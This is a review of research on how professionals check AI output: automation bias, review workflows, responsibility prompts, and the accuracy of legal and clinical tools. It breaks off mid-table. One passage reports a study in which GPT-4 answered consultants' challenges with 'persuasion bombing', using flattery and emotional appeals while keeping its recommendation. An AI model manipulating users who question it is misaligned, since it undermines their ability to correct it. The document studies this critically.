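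Two other medical studies are more favourable to experts. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians but made no difference to specialists. Biased output removed much of the benefit. Specialists who gain nothing from good suggestions presumably don't rely on them much, which should also limit the harm from bad ones, but it means the tool isn't worth buying for them.

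*A large language model for complex cardiology care* comes closest to showing that expert review works. General cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical language model from Google, and reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. The paper says these were "most often identified" when a cardiologist oversaw the model, and that the combination made fewer errors overall. Many of the hallucinations were mild, such as assuming a patient's sex, and AMIE corrected itself when the cardiologists questioned it. But the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it leaves out any hallucination they believed.

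Results across the wider literature conflict. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) examined 37 studies of people using AI that explains its recommendations. Some found automation bias and others found little or none. Studies of domain experts disagreed even when the systems all worked in the same way, suggesting one option for the user to accept or reject. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that the studies describe their tasks too poorly and test too few of the systems' intended users, so that results from quite different situations are compared with each other.

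They also suggest why experts might be safer in their own work: people with more domain knowledge depend less on the AI's explanation of a recommendation, because they can decide from the raw data. This protects experts only when they have the raw data in front of them and can read it. A pathologist has the tissue image, but a lawyer who asks whether a court accepted notice by email is asking because they don't have the judgment at hand. Twenty years in contract law would help the lawyer notice an implausible answer and read the judgment quickly, but wouldn't tell them what the court held.

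Experts' attitude to AI seems to matter less than their knowledge. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians used an AI system that wrongly classed some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug more effective for them, regardless of their own views on AI or on this system's reliability. Telling staff to be sceptical may therefore achieve little.

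### Whether fluent explanations mislead experts

Mammogram ratings misled radiologists badly even though they gave only a category, with no explanation, so automation bias doesn't require fluent writing. Fluent writing could still make the bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that none of the studies it identified had tested directly.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), participants saw an image classifier's diagnoses with a confidence figure, and some also saw an explanation. One type of explanation was text written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. Among 623 lay people who had to tell melanomas from harmless moles, wrong diagnoses lowered accuracy by 14.6 points without an explanation and by 21.1 points with the written one. Correct diagnoses raised it by 8.6 and 13.4 points respectively.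 The written explanation therefore made lay people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right.

The 153 primary care physicians in the second experiment did not show this pattern. Xu and colleagues report that the physicians benefited from AI assistance and resisted its errors even when the errors came with a written explanation. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which covers the version of the study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, calls expertise a "firewall". Xu's explanation is that experts can test the AI's reasoning against what they already know, whereas less experienced users treat that reasoning as part of the evidence.

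The physicians' task makes this resistance hard to interpret, however. They had to name skin diseases from photographs in free text, and without AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice left their accuracy almost no room to fall. The lay people started at 69.7% on a question with two possible answers. Xu and colleagues warn against comparing the two experiments directly. A better comparison is with 320 medical students who did the physicians' task and, according to Columbia DBMI, deferred to wrong advice noticeably more. Physicians also deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own, which matters for designing confirmation steps.

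In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 20 cases with scans to 101 US radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years in medicine. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output, including any errors, in one of three formats.

| Format of GPT-4's output | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists who gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
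|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses in order, each with a short justification | 65% (first diagnosis) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation that came with the wrong diagnosis was correct. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning diagnosed 12.2 percentage points more cases correctly than those who worked alone, and were no more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis than those who saw hardly any explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning gives an expert something to check. The list of five diagnoses did worst, perhaps because it looks complete and discourages the reader from thinking of a sixth.

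This is the best evidence that a fluent explanation doesn't have to mislead experts, though it is weaker than the table suggests. GPT-4 got different cases wrong in each format, so the last column compares responses to different errors. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where all the formats were equally right or equally wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. They point out that this restriction also removes the cases where the model's help made the most difference. Also, a radiologist who gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 may have reached it independently.

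*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, a 2026 paper on how people respond to a model's displayed reasoning, notes that almost every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong. It treats deference as dependent on the user and the task, which fits these results better than either a general warning about fluent prose or a general trust in expertise. For a law firm, the useful distinction is probably between reasoning that a lawyer can check from memory and reasoning that rests on a source. A contract lawyer can assess a step such as "email counts as writing, so the clause is satisfied" from memory, but needs the judgment to check a claim that "the court held that the email sufficed".

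### What professionals report about their own checking

People's accounts of their own habits are much more reassuring than the trial results. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* reports interviews with trainees in general practice in Germany about their use of language models. Most said the decision stayed with the physician, and one said of an AI's answer, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it." Most had come across hallucinations, including invented references. Three recalled a case in which they had been at risk of being strongly influenced by AI. Some thought younger or less experienced colleagues were more likely to rely on AI too much.

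These statements may be sincere, but someone who adopted a confident error without noticing it cannot report it. The physicians in Pakistan had been taught to evaluate a model's output critically, and many would probably have described themselves in similar terms.

Industry surveys often do not measure whether experts catch wrong answers. Raconteur, a business publication, reports that 76% of the firms in a 2026 survey by the UK's Management Consultancies Association use AI to research and gather information. The association's chief executive says that firms combine it with human expertise to keep the output accurate, but the 76% figure does not measure how many of their consultants open the sources.

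### Published failures in consulting, law and research

Some errors have got past professionals and into published reports. In 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined a 2025 report by EY Canada on fraud in loyalty programmes. According to Raconteur, it found that 16 of the 27 citations were to sources that don't exist and that another four might not exist online. The Canadian news outlet The Independent found at least four nonexistent citations in a health workforce plan that Deloitte had written for Newfoundland and Labrador for C$1.6 million. Deloitte Australia refunded part of its fee for a welfare system report that contained three invented citations and an invented quotation from a judge.

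KPMG International withdrew a report called *Redefining Excellence in the Age of AI* because it contained false case studies of AI use at organisations including the bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service. The Irish Times' *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI*, citing the Financial Times, credits GPTZero with the discovery. It also mentions a Mississippi judge who paused a case because lawyers on both sides had used AI to prepare their filings. The database of court decisions involving AI hallucinations contains many similar cases.

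GPTZero profits from concern about AI-written text, so its findings are worth checking. Anyone can search for the 16 missing sources, but readers cannot independently confirm its estimate of a 72% chance that AI wrote the whole EY report, because that figure comes from GPTZero's own detection software.

However well documented they are, such cases can't give an acceptance rate. The number of failures that become public is

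answers used in the work × share wrong × share of those adopted × share of those discovered

and only the product is visible. Suppose that a consultancy's staff get 10,000 answers from a model, 1,000 of them wrong, and that ten errors come to light. Staff may have adopted 100 of the wrong answers, of which outsiders found a tenth, or only 20, of which outsiders found half. The acceptance rate is 10% in one case and 2% in the other. The public cases in consulting, like those in the courts, also lean towards invented sources.

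Because the number of research papers is known, invented references can be measured as a rate, which is more informative than a list of scandals. Raconteur describes a study in *The Lancet* that found a twelvefold rise in invented references in biomedical papers between 2023 and early 2026, to 56.9 per 10,000 papers. This rate doesn't measure how often experts accept a model's wrong answers, because it includes papers whose authors never used a model. It could also rise twelvefold because more authors use models, even if each of them checks as carefully as before.

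Another study that Raconteur mentions found that 2% of citations in papers on the Social Science Research Network repository were hallucinated. If each paper has 40 references, that would be 8,000 invented citations in 10,000 papers, more than a hundred times the biomedical figure. The repository accepts papers that no journal has reviewed, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a gap. The two studies may well have differed in what they counted as invented, and a search that misses obscure but real sources would inflate the higher figure.

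A single report can still be informative about what happened inside a firm. If GPTZero's count for the EY report is right, 11 of the 27 citations were not among those it classed as nonexistent. A reviewer who picked three citations at random and looked them up would have found all three among those 11 only

(11/27) × (10/26) × (9/25) ≈ 6%

of the time. A check of three citations, which takes a few minutes, would therefore have had a 94% chance of turning up at least one invented source. Either nobody made that check before publication, or somebody made it and the firm published anyway. The dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study failed differently, because they had the passage in front of them, read it and thought it supported the wrong answer. A rule that makes reviewers open every source would have caught the invented citations in the EY report, but the dermatologists were already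 working under such a rule.

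## How confirmation steps work and which designs catch more errors

The number of errors a confirmation step catches depends on what the person must do before approving an answer. A firm can require a person to approve every answer without specifying this. Approval might then mean clicking a button or reading each cited passage, as the dermatologists did.

### The parts of a confirmation step

A confirmation step has four parts: what the reviewer sees, how much work it takes to check the answer, what the reviewer already knows, and what happens after a rejection. The simplest design for the email question puts the model's answer above an "approve" button, and all four parts then push the lawyer towards approval. The lawyer sees a fluent paragraph and the name of a real case. Approving takes a second, while checking means leaving the screen, finding the judgment and reading it. A lawyer who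 doesn't know the judgment has nothing to compare the answer with. After rejecting the answer, the lawyer still owes the client a reply and has to research it from scratch.

A stricter design keeps the button inactive until the lawyer has opened the judgment and marked the sentence that states the court's decision. Skipping the check no longer saves time, and a lawyer who is looking for the decision is less likely to stop at the supplier's argument. The lawyer can still mark the wrong sentence, just as the dermatologists often misjudged passages they had read. A firm could go further and ask the lawyer to write down what the court held before seeing the model's version.

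Opening the judgment does nothing for errors that lie elsewhere, so the design has to match the kind of error:

| Error in the email answer | "Approve" button | Opening the judgment | Opening the client's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented judgment | Caught only if the lawyer looks it up | Caught, since there is nothing to open | Missed |
| Reversed holding | Caught only if the lawyer knows the case | Caught if the lawyer reads the right passage | Missed |
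| Right rule, wrong contract | Caught only if the lawyer remembers the contract | Missed | Caught if the lawyer compares the clause with the rule |
| Missing condition (the copy) | Caught only if the lawyer remembers the contract | Missed | Caught if the lawyer reads the whole notice clause |

Each added check takes time. Suppose the model saves a lawyer 30 minutes per question, and opening and reading the judgment takes 15. Over 1,000 answers, the checks use 250 of the 500 hours saved. If 100 answers are wrong and the checks catch 80 of them, the firm spends about three hours per error caught. If only 10 are wrong and the checks catch 8, it spends about 31 hours per error caught. That may be worthwhile for advice on ending a large contract, but hardly for a routine question about office procedure.

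In an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, a practitioner advises firms to focus human review on the highest-risk output. The practitioner also distinguishes review before use from later audits, general policies and monitoring of overall performance. Only review before use can stop a particular wrong answer from doing harm, but it is the slowest and most expensive control.

### Why reviewers stop checking

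The same arithmetic helps explain why review weakens as tools improve. A lawyer whose tool is wrong once in 100 answers will usually check dozens in a row without finding an error, and each clean result makes the next check seem less necessary. Checking can also use up the hours a tool saves, according to Axios, which gives no measurement. The article on Mondaq adds that a firm may already have promised that saving to its clients as lower fees, leaving each lawyer with more work and less time to review it.

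In a survey of more than 1,000 employed US adults, 35% said they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it, according to Trade and Industry Development's *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (2026). The survey comes from Resume Now, which sells a CV-writing tool. It covers all kinds of work, so someone who doesn't check an AI-written invitation to a staff lunch counts the same as someone who doesn't check advice to a client.

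Reviewers may also miss errors because nobody holds them to account. Axios reported in May 2026 that service workers failed to check AI output mainly because no one was paying attention to the errors. The underlying paper, *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026), describes six experiments in which 1,370 people imagined themselves in a service job and reviewed text that an AI had supposedly written.

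In one experiment, participants checked four social media posts for a clothing shop against a short list of facts. One post wrongly said that the shop was open around the clock, and another promised free shipping on all orders. The researchers told half the participants to verify everything thoroughly, justify their decisions and submit the posts to a manager. They told the other half that basic verification was enough and that the posts could go straight to the client. In a second experiment, 160 retail workers reviewed a summary of customer feedback. The summary praised colour options that no customer had mentioned.

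People who felt less accountable for checking reported more complacency, and people who reported more complacency accepted more wrong text. Each extra point on the complacency scale multiplied the odds of accepting the false opening hours by about 1.75 and the odds of accepting the false feedback summary by about 1.7. Complacency was not reliably linked to accepting the two accurate posts.

These results support a weaker claim than the one in Axios. Le and Kunz's main analysis uses how accountable people said they felt, rather than which instructions they were randomly assigned. A generally careless person might feel less accountable and also check less, without one causing the other. In the experiment with the shop's posts, average accountability scores differed only slightly between the two sets of instructions (6.07 and 5.63). Most participants were also not recruited for experience in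 a service job.

In another of the experiments, a customer had reported a missing charger, and the AI's refund report left this out. Le and Kunz varied how complicated the refund procedure was and whether participants had other urgent tasks. Feeling unaccountable was most strongly associated with complacency when the procedure was complicated and other tasks were waiting. The link was weak or absent in the other three combinations. Accountability may therefore matter most for busy professionals with complicated files, though the participants only read about the other tasks and didn't have to do them.

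### When the reviewer argues with the model

A study of professionals at Boston Consulting Group suggests that asking a model whether it is sure can make matters worse. For a lawyer who doubts the answer about email notice, asking feels like checking and is quicker than opening the judgment.

According to Walsh's summary for the MIT Sloan School of Management, *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, the researchers followed 72 of the firm's consultants as they used GPT-4. The consultants had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts, an average of about 60 per person, and classified the persuasive techniques in the replies.

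When consultants asked GPT-4 for justification or pointed out problems, it tended to defend its recommendation more strongly, a pattern the researchers call "persuasion bombing". The first replies added statistics and other supporting information. If a consultant pressed further, the replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. After more questions, the replies combined claims of credibility, logical argument and attempts to build rapport.

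The study shows how one model responded to challenges. One of the researchers, Hila Lifshitz of Warwick Business School, concludes that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". Persuasive replies alone can't support such a broad conclusion. It would also need a measure of how often those replies led consultants to accept a wrong recommendation, which Walsh's summary doesn't include.

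The education writer Stephen Downes also objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the investment task may have no correct answer, in which case defending a recommendation is not necessarily a fault. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the sample as 244 consultants rather than 72. The 72 may be those who tried to validate the model's output, but neither account explains the difference.

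Other evidence also casts doubt on questioning a model as a way to check it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people answered difficult questions with a model's help. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. People probably ask more about the questions they find hardest, so the longer conversations may not have misled them. Jones and colleagues' finding that conversations persuade more than bare answers is stronger evidence, though their model was instructed to persuade.

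The consulting study recommends checking facts outside the chat, asking the model for neutral prose, and using separate models to criticise its answers. Walsh's summary reports no trial of these remedies. Checking outside the chat is the easiest to justify, because a source such as a court judgment contains information that the model's reply may not.

### Whether the person or the model answers first

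Many proposals for better review have people form their own answer before they see the model's, which in principle keeps the model's answer from shaping theirs. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this idea with 70 US physicians, almost all in internal medicine.

The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. They used a version of GPT-4 with instructions for discussing diagnoses. In one group, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the other, 43 physicians first answered with conventional resources such as Google and PubMed, then pasted their answers into the AI. It gave its own analysis, listed where that agreed and disagreed with the physician's, and criticised each proposed diagnosis. The physicians could then revise their answers. This second workflow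 combines two remedies, since the physician judges first and the AI then checks the physician's work.

Two physicians graded each answer on the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group it came from. Participants scored 75% with conventional resources alone, 82% when the AI came second and 85% when it came first. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). However, participants who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps alone.

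The trial therefore doesn't support the idea that answering first produces better work on average. It is harder to say what the trial shows about confident errors, because Everett and colleagues planted none and didn't report results separately for cases where the AI was wrong. The AI alone averaged 87%, higher than either group of physicians. When an assistant is that good, a workflow that makes people follow it more will raise their scores, even if they also accept more of its mistakes. Xu and colleagues did find that physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer first.

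An invented example shows how both findings can hold. A model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. Lawyers who see its answer first end up right on 98% of those 900 questions and 30% of the other 100. Lawyers who give their own answer before seeing the model's end up right on 93% of the 900 and 55% of the 100.

| Lawyers' final wrong answers | Model answers first | Lawyer answers first |
|---|---|---|
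| Where the model was right | 18 | 63 |
| Where the model was wrong | 70 | 45 |
| Total | 88 | 108 |

Lawyers who answer first catch 25 more of the model's errors but also keep 45 more of their own. At these rates, answering first would reduce wrong answers overall only if the model were right less than about 83% of the time. A firm might still prefer it for work where the model's errors do more harm than the lawyers' own.

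Physicians took longer in Everett and colleagues' second workflow, averaging 688 seconds per case compared with 631 when the AI came first. The difference was statistically reliable only after the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions, which increased it to 92 seconds. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after physicians saw the AI's analysis and fell in 8%. Some of the rise may have come from taking a second look at the case, because the comparison was with the same physicians' first answers.

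For anyone designing a review, the most useful finding is that the AI's analysis was not reliably independent of the physician's. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, quotes instructions telling the model to analyse the case before considering the physician's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, however, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time if the AI had received them, and only 3% of the time if it had not. A physician could easily have mistaken this overlap for confirmation.

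A lawyer could get the same false reassurance by writing "I think the court accepted the email, please check", and would learn little if the model agreed. Software could avoid this by storing the model's answer before the model receives the lawyer's view, and showing that answer to the lawyer only after they have given their own answer. This is more reliable than telling the model to ignore text it has already received.

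### Telling reviewers that they are responsible

If reviewers who aren't held accountable check less, a firm might expect a lawyer to check more carefully after being notified that they bear full responsibility. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested a similar idea in an online experiment with 96 licensed physicians. Each physician diagnosed ten cases adapted from the Chinese medical licensing examination. After each diagnosis, they saw GPT-5.2's advice and reasons, and could revise their answer if the advice differed from it.

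The groups differed only in what they were told in the software about how physicians and AI developers shared responsibility. One group was told that physicians had full responsibility, one that they shared it equally with the developers, and a control group was told nothing about it. A fourth had a "dynamic" arrangement, which Liu and Wu explain as reminding physicians of their responsibility when they disagreed with the AI. Calibration here means the gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

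| Group (24 physicians each) | Final accuracy | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no measurable difference. Sharing responsibility equally clearly worsened calibration and may have lowered accuracy, though the evidence for lower accuracy is weak (−9.6 points, 95% confidence interval −19.9 to 0.7). The dynamic arrangement raised accuracy by 12.5 points (4.3 to 20.7). A general notice on a tool's login page may therefore achieve less than a prompt that appears when a lawyer's answer differs from the model's.

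The groups were small, however, and Liu and Wu changed both the opening statement and the later prompts, so the experiment can't show which change worked. Final accuracy could also have improved because physicians got better at rejecting GPT-5.2's errors or because they accepted its correct advice more readily, and only the first would help with confident errors.

If the physician's diagnosis matched the AI's, the software went straight to the next case. Many confirmation steps have the same gap. Skipping these cases saves effort, but nobody reconsiders an error that the person and the model share. Such errors may be frequent, since the dermatologists' unaided accuracy was much lower on the questions their tool got wrong. A lawyer whose mistaken memory of the email judgment matched the model's answer would pass this kind of review without opening the judgment.

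### Showing evidence, counterarguments and conditions

Placing evidence beside each claim makes the claim easier to check. The dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study had such a display, and it protected them mainly when they noticed that the passage didn't support the answer. The study had no group without the passages, so we can't tell from it how many errors the display itself prevented.

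People who look for evidence themselves can also miss a model's errors. In the second of two studies by Recchia and colleagues, people without special expertise read long answers from GPT-4 and then researched the claims online. One group also had GPT-4's guidance on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues treat this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. A lawyer who searches for "notice by email valid" after reading the model's answer will probably find cases that seem to support it.

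Their first study tried to counter this bias by also showing people the case against the answer. The 192 participants answered difficult two-option questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and they knew that it was usually right. Half of them read arguments that GPT-4 had written for each option before a free conversation with it. This helped when the model's answer was wrong, but it did not improve accuracy overall.

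The lack of an overall gain suggests a trade-off, because a persuasive argument for the wrong option can lead people to abandon a right answer. If a model is right 75% of the time, a 5-point drop in people's accuracy when it is right cancels a 15-point gain when it is wrong. If the model is right 95% of the time, a drop of about 0.8 points cancels the same gain. Counterarguments therefore best suit decisions where a wrong answer does much more harm than unnecessary doubt about a right one.

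Omissions call for a different display, one that states the conditions an answer depends on. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, tested a tool that lists treatment options, what must be true before each can go ahead, and what to do if a condition fails. They asked 250 physicians to write treatment strategies for nine cases each: three unaided, three with a retrieval tool and three with the conditional tool. Scores from 0 to 100 measured how many of an expert panel's requirements each strategy met.

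The physicians averaged 53.4 unaided, 61.1 with the retrieval tool and 66.3 with the conditional tool. The two tools used the same knowledge base, so the difference probably comes mostly from how the conditional tool organised the information. The largest gains were on the treatment options and their conditions. An equivalent answer to the email question might be "email is enough if the contract permits it and if you also send a copy to the registered office", with each condition as a separate item to confirm.

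Wang and colleagues measured how complete the strategies were but didn't test whether physicians would notice a wrong or missing condition in the tool's output. A list can also discourage people from looking beyond it, as the list of five diagnoses may have done for the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study. For example, a lawyer might confirm both conditions in the email answer without checking the contract for a third.

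### Test errors, second reviewers and selective review

A firm could plant known errors among its model's answers and tell reviewers at once when they miss one. This addresses two causes of weak review, the rarity of errors and the lack of immediate feedback. If 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong, adding 20 planted errors raises the share of wrong answers from 1% to about 3%, which gives reviewers more reason to stay alert. Immediate feedback, combined with payment, made Shaw and Nave's participants reject more wrong advice.

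Planted errors also measure how well the review works. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, their true detection rate could be anywhere between about 40% and 80%, so a useful estimate takes many more planted errors. At 15 minutes per check, reviewing 100 of them takes 25 hours of lawyers' time. The software must also remove every one before an answer reaches a client. If the planted errors are mostly invented citations, reviewers may learn to find those and still miss reversed holdings.

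Adding a second reviewer roughly doubles the time spent checking but usually falls well short of halving the errors missed, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose that, of 100 errors, 50 are easy ones that each lawyer catches 90% of the time, and 50 are hard ones that each catches 10% of the time. One lawyer then catches 50 on average, and two working independently catch about 59. They would catch 75 if each had a 50% chance of catching every error. The reversed holding is likely to be hard for both lawyers to catch if they read the same misleading passage.

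A second reviewer may also make the first less careful. In an experiment about scheduling appointments, Le and Kunz found that complacency reduced people's willingness to check the AI's output, and that this effect was stronger when the task depended on several people than when they worked alone. They suggest that people in a team expect someone else to notice mistakes. The experiment measured willingness to check rather than actual checking, so it is only indirect evidence about review by two lawyers. Hiding the first lawyer's verdict from the second is a sensible precaution. So is giving them different jobs, with one reading the judgment and the other comparing the answer with the client's contract.

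Selective review instead sends fewer answers to a person. The *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them by AUROC, but its help did not improve their performance on average because they gave its output too little weight. Rajpurkar therefore proposed that the AI handle the cases where it is confident and that clinicians read the rest.

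The study shows that experts also reject good advice. But it concerns an image classifier, and with language models the proposal would leave unreviewed the errors that a model repeats with full confidence. A firm that reviews selectively should therefore also check a random sample of the confident answers.

### What laws and professional duties require of reviewers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and remain aware of automation bias. Liu and Wu's result for full responsibility gives some reason to doubt that a reminder alone changes much, and the physicians in Pakistan were still much less accurate when ChatGPT was wrong, even after awareness training.

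Article 14 doesn't set a detection rate or a minimum time per answer, and it doesn't require reviewers to open sources. A system with a clear "reject" button and a warning about automation bias could meet much of the article's wording even if reviewers approved nearly everything. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the article does require at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. The Act's high-risk list covers tools that help judges to research and interpret the law, but not ordinary research tools in law firms.

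For most lawyers, professional duties therefore matter more. According to the article on Mondaq, negligence law holds professionals to the standard of reasonable care in their profession, and courts have already punished lawyers for filing invented citations. Lawyers remain responsible for their filings, whatever tools they use. It is still unsettled what courts will consider reasonable when a whole profession uses AI. According to the same article, nobody has good figures on how often lawyers misdescribed cases before they had AI, so it is difficult to say how much checking would restore the earlier standard.

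These duties establish who will bear the blame but give lawyers little guidance on how to review an answer. They also haven't stopped invented citations. The database of court decisions involving AI hallucinations listed 979 cases on 1 March 2026, according to Haber (2026), and 1,598 in June. Some of that growth may reflect better reporting or older cases found late. But looking up a citation takes only a minute or two, and the threat of punishment evidently didn't lead everyone to do it. A rule that lawyers must confirm an answer before using it would be easier to follow and enforce if it also required them to record the source they opened and the passage they relied on.

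## Whether tools limited to one field and owned by its experts make fewer errors

If a tool limited to one field makes fewer errors, reviewers have fewer to catch. Vendors tend to sell such a tool as a single product, but it may combine several changes that prevent different errors.

### Scope, sources and ownership

A firm can limit the tasks that a tool accepts. A contract tool might reject tax questions and require the lawyer to upload the contract before it assesses whether a notice is valid. The firm can also have the tool answer from a curated collection of documents, which someone selects and keeps up to date, or give experts in the field ownership of the tool. The firm can make any of these changes without the others.

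| Error in the email answer | Limiting the tasks | Curated collection | Expert ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented judgment | Little effect | Much less likely if the tool can cite only documents in the collection | Tests should expose it |
| Reversed holding | Little effect | Remains, because the tool can misread a real judgment | Tests expose it if the grader reads the judgment |
| Right rule, wrong contract | Less likely if the tool requires the contract | Remains unless the tool also has the contract | Tests drawn from real files can expose it |
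| Missing condition (the copy) | Less likely if the tool works through a fixed list of conditions | Less likely if a guide in the collection lists the conditions | Experts know which conditions to test for |

Experts who own a tool look for types of error and then change the tool's tasks, documents or model to prevent them, rather than correcting individual answers. Ownership can therefore only reduce errors that somebody notices in a test or in use.

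### Legal research tools in 2024

Legal research products were an early test of whether curated collections reduce errors. Their vendors claimed that retrieval almost eliminated hallucination, and LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested such claims with 202 questions on US law. The researchers, from Stanford and Yale, registered the questions publicly beforehand so that they could not choose them based on the results.

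Eighty of the questions were general legal research, 70 depended on a particular court or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. Magesh and colleagues graded the responses by hand. They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support what it said. They counted a response as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or answered correctly without citing authority.

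| Product | Documents it searched | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | Cases, statutes and commentary | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Cases, statutes and Westlaw's own notes | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | Guides by the vendor's lawyers | 20% | 62% | about 18% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which answered from memory without any documents.

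Ask Practical Law AI is the closest of the three to a test of expert curation, because it answered only from a collection that more than 650 lawyers had written and edited. Practice guides don't cover every judgment the questions asked about, which probably explains much of the tool's incompleteness. Declining such questions would have been safe, but the tool still gave many wrong answers despite its good documents. Excluding incomplete answers, nearly half of the rest contained a hallucination (18 of 38), compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI (17 of 82).

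Many of the errors that Magesh and colleagues describe are misstatements of real sources. Westlaw's tool reported that a California court had found a ban on running a grocery store potentially unenforceable, when the court had reversed a lower court's finding to that effect. In another answer, it attributed the defendant company's promise to the court. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on camping on state land as current law and cited the judgment that had struck it down. In each case, a lawyer who clicked on the link would have found a real judgment on the right subject.

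Westlaw's tool often stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the answer first and then suppressed any citation that carried a warning flag. If so, this apparent safeguard made errors harder to find, because it removed the flagged citation but left the overruled rule in the answer. An experienced lawyer testing the tool might well have asked why some sentences had no citation.

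These figures are out of date, because the researchers ran the tests between March and May 2024 and LexisNexis released a new version soon afterwards. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, turned down the researchers' three requests to test AI-Assisted Research and agreed only after the first results were out.

### A later legal test with a general model

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) found that a general model with web search, ChatGPT Team, was about as accurate as the specialist legal tools Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, based on answers collected in July 2025. Law firms including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith supplied 200 research questions with reference answers, which no vendor saw beforehand. Lawyers and law librarians graded the products' answers without knowing which product each came from.

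The legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. These averages include partial credit, so they don't mean that a fifth of the answers were wrong. The legal products averaged six points higher than ChatGPT on authority, which measured whether an answer cited relevant and valid sources. Lawyers working without generative AI scored lower than all four products on both measures, partly because their shorter answers left out elements that the reference answers required.

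Compared with the 2024 result, this one suggests that much of the specialist tools' earlier advantage may have come from retrieval rather than from anything specific to law. GPT-4 had no documents to consult in the Stanford test, while ChatGPT could search the web in the later one. The models and questions also differed, so this is only a plausible explanation.

A curated collection can also be a disadvantage. ChatGPT cited better sources than the legal products in only one category, questions that required the most recent information. Vals AI points out that legal products often search only their own databases, while ChatGPT searches the web by default. If a court changed the rule on email notice last week, the change might appear on the open web before it appears in the database.

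The published tools may be better than the market as a whole, because Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Vals AI also has a customer relationship with at least one of the participants. Neither LexisNexis nor Westlaw is among the published tools. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) notes that Thomson Reuters took part in an earlier Vals report, but on tasks such as summarising documents and extracting information from them.

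### Contradictory results from clinical tools

Two large comparisons from June 2026 reached opposite conclusions about OpenEvidence, a widely used tool that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes one, which Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, published in *Nature Medicine*. The other is *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026).

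| | NYU Langone | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
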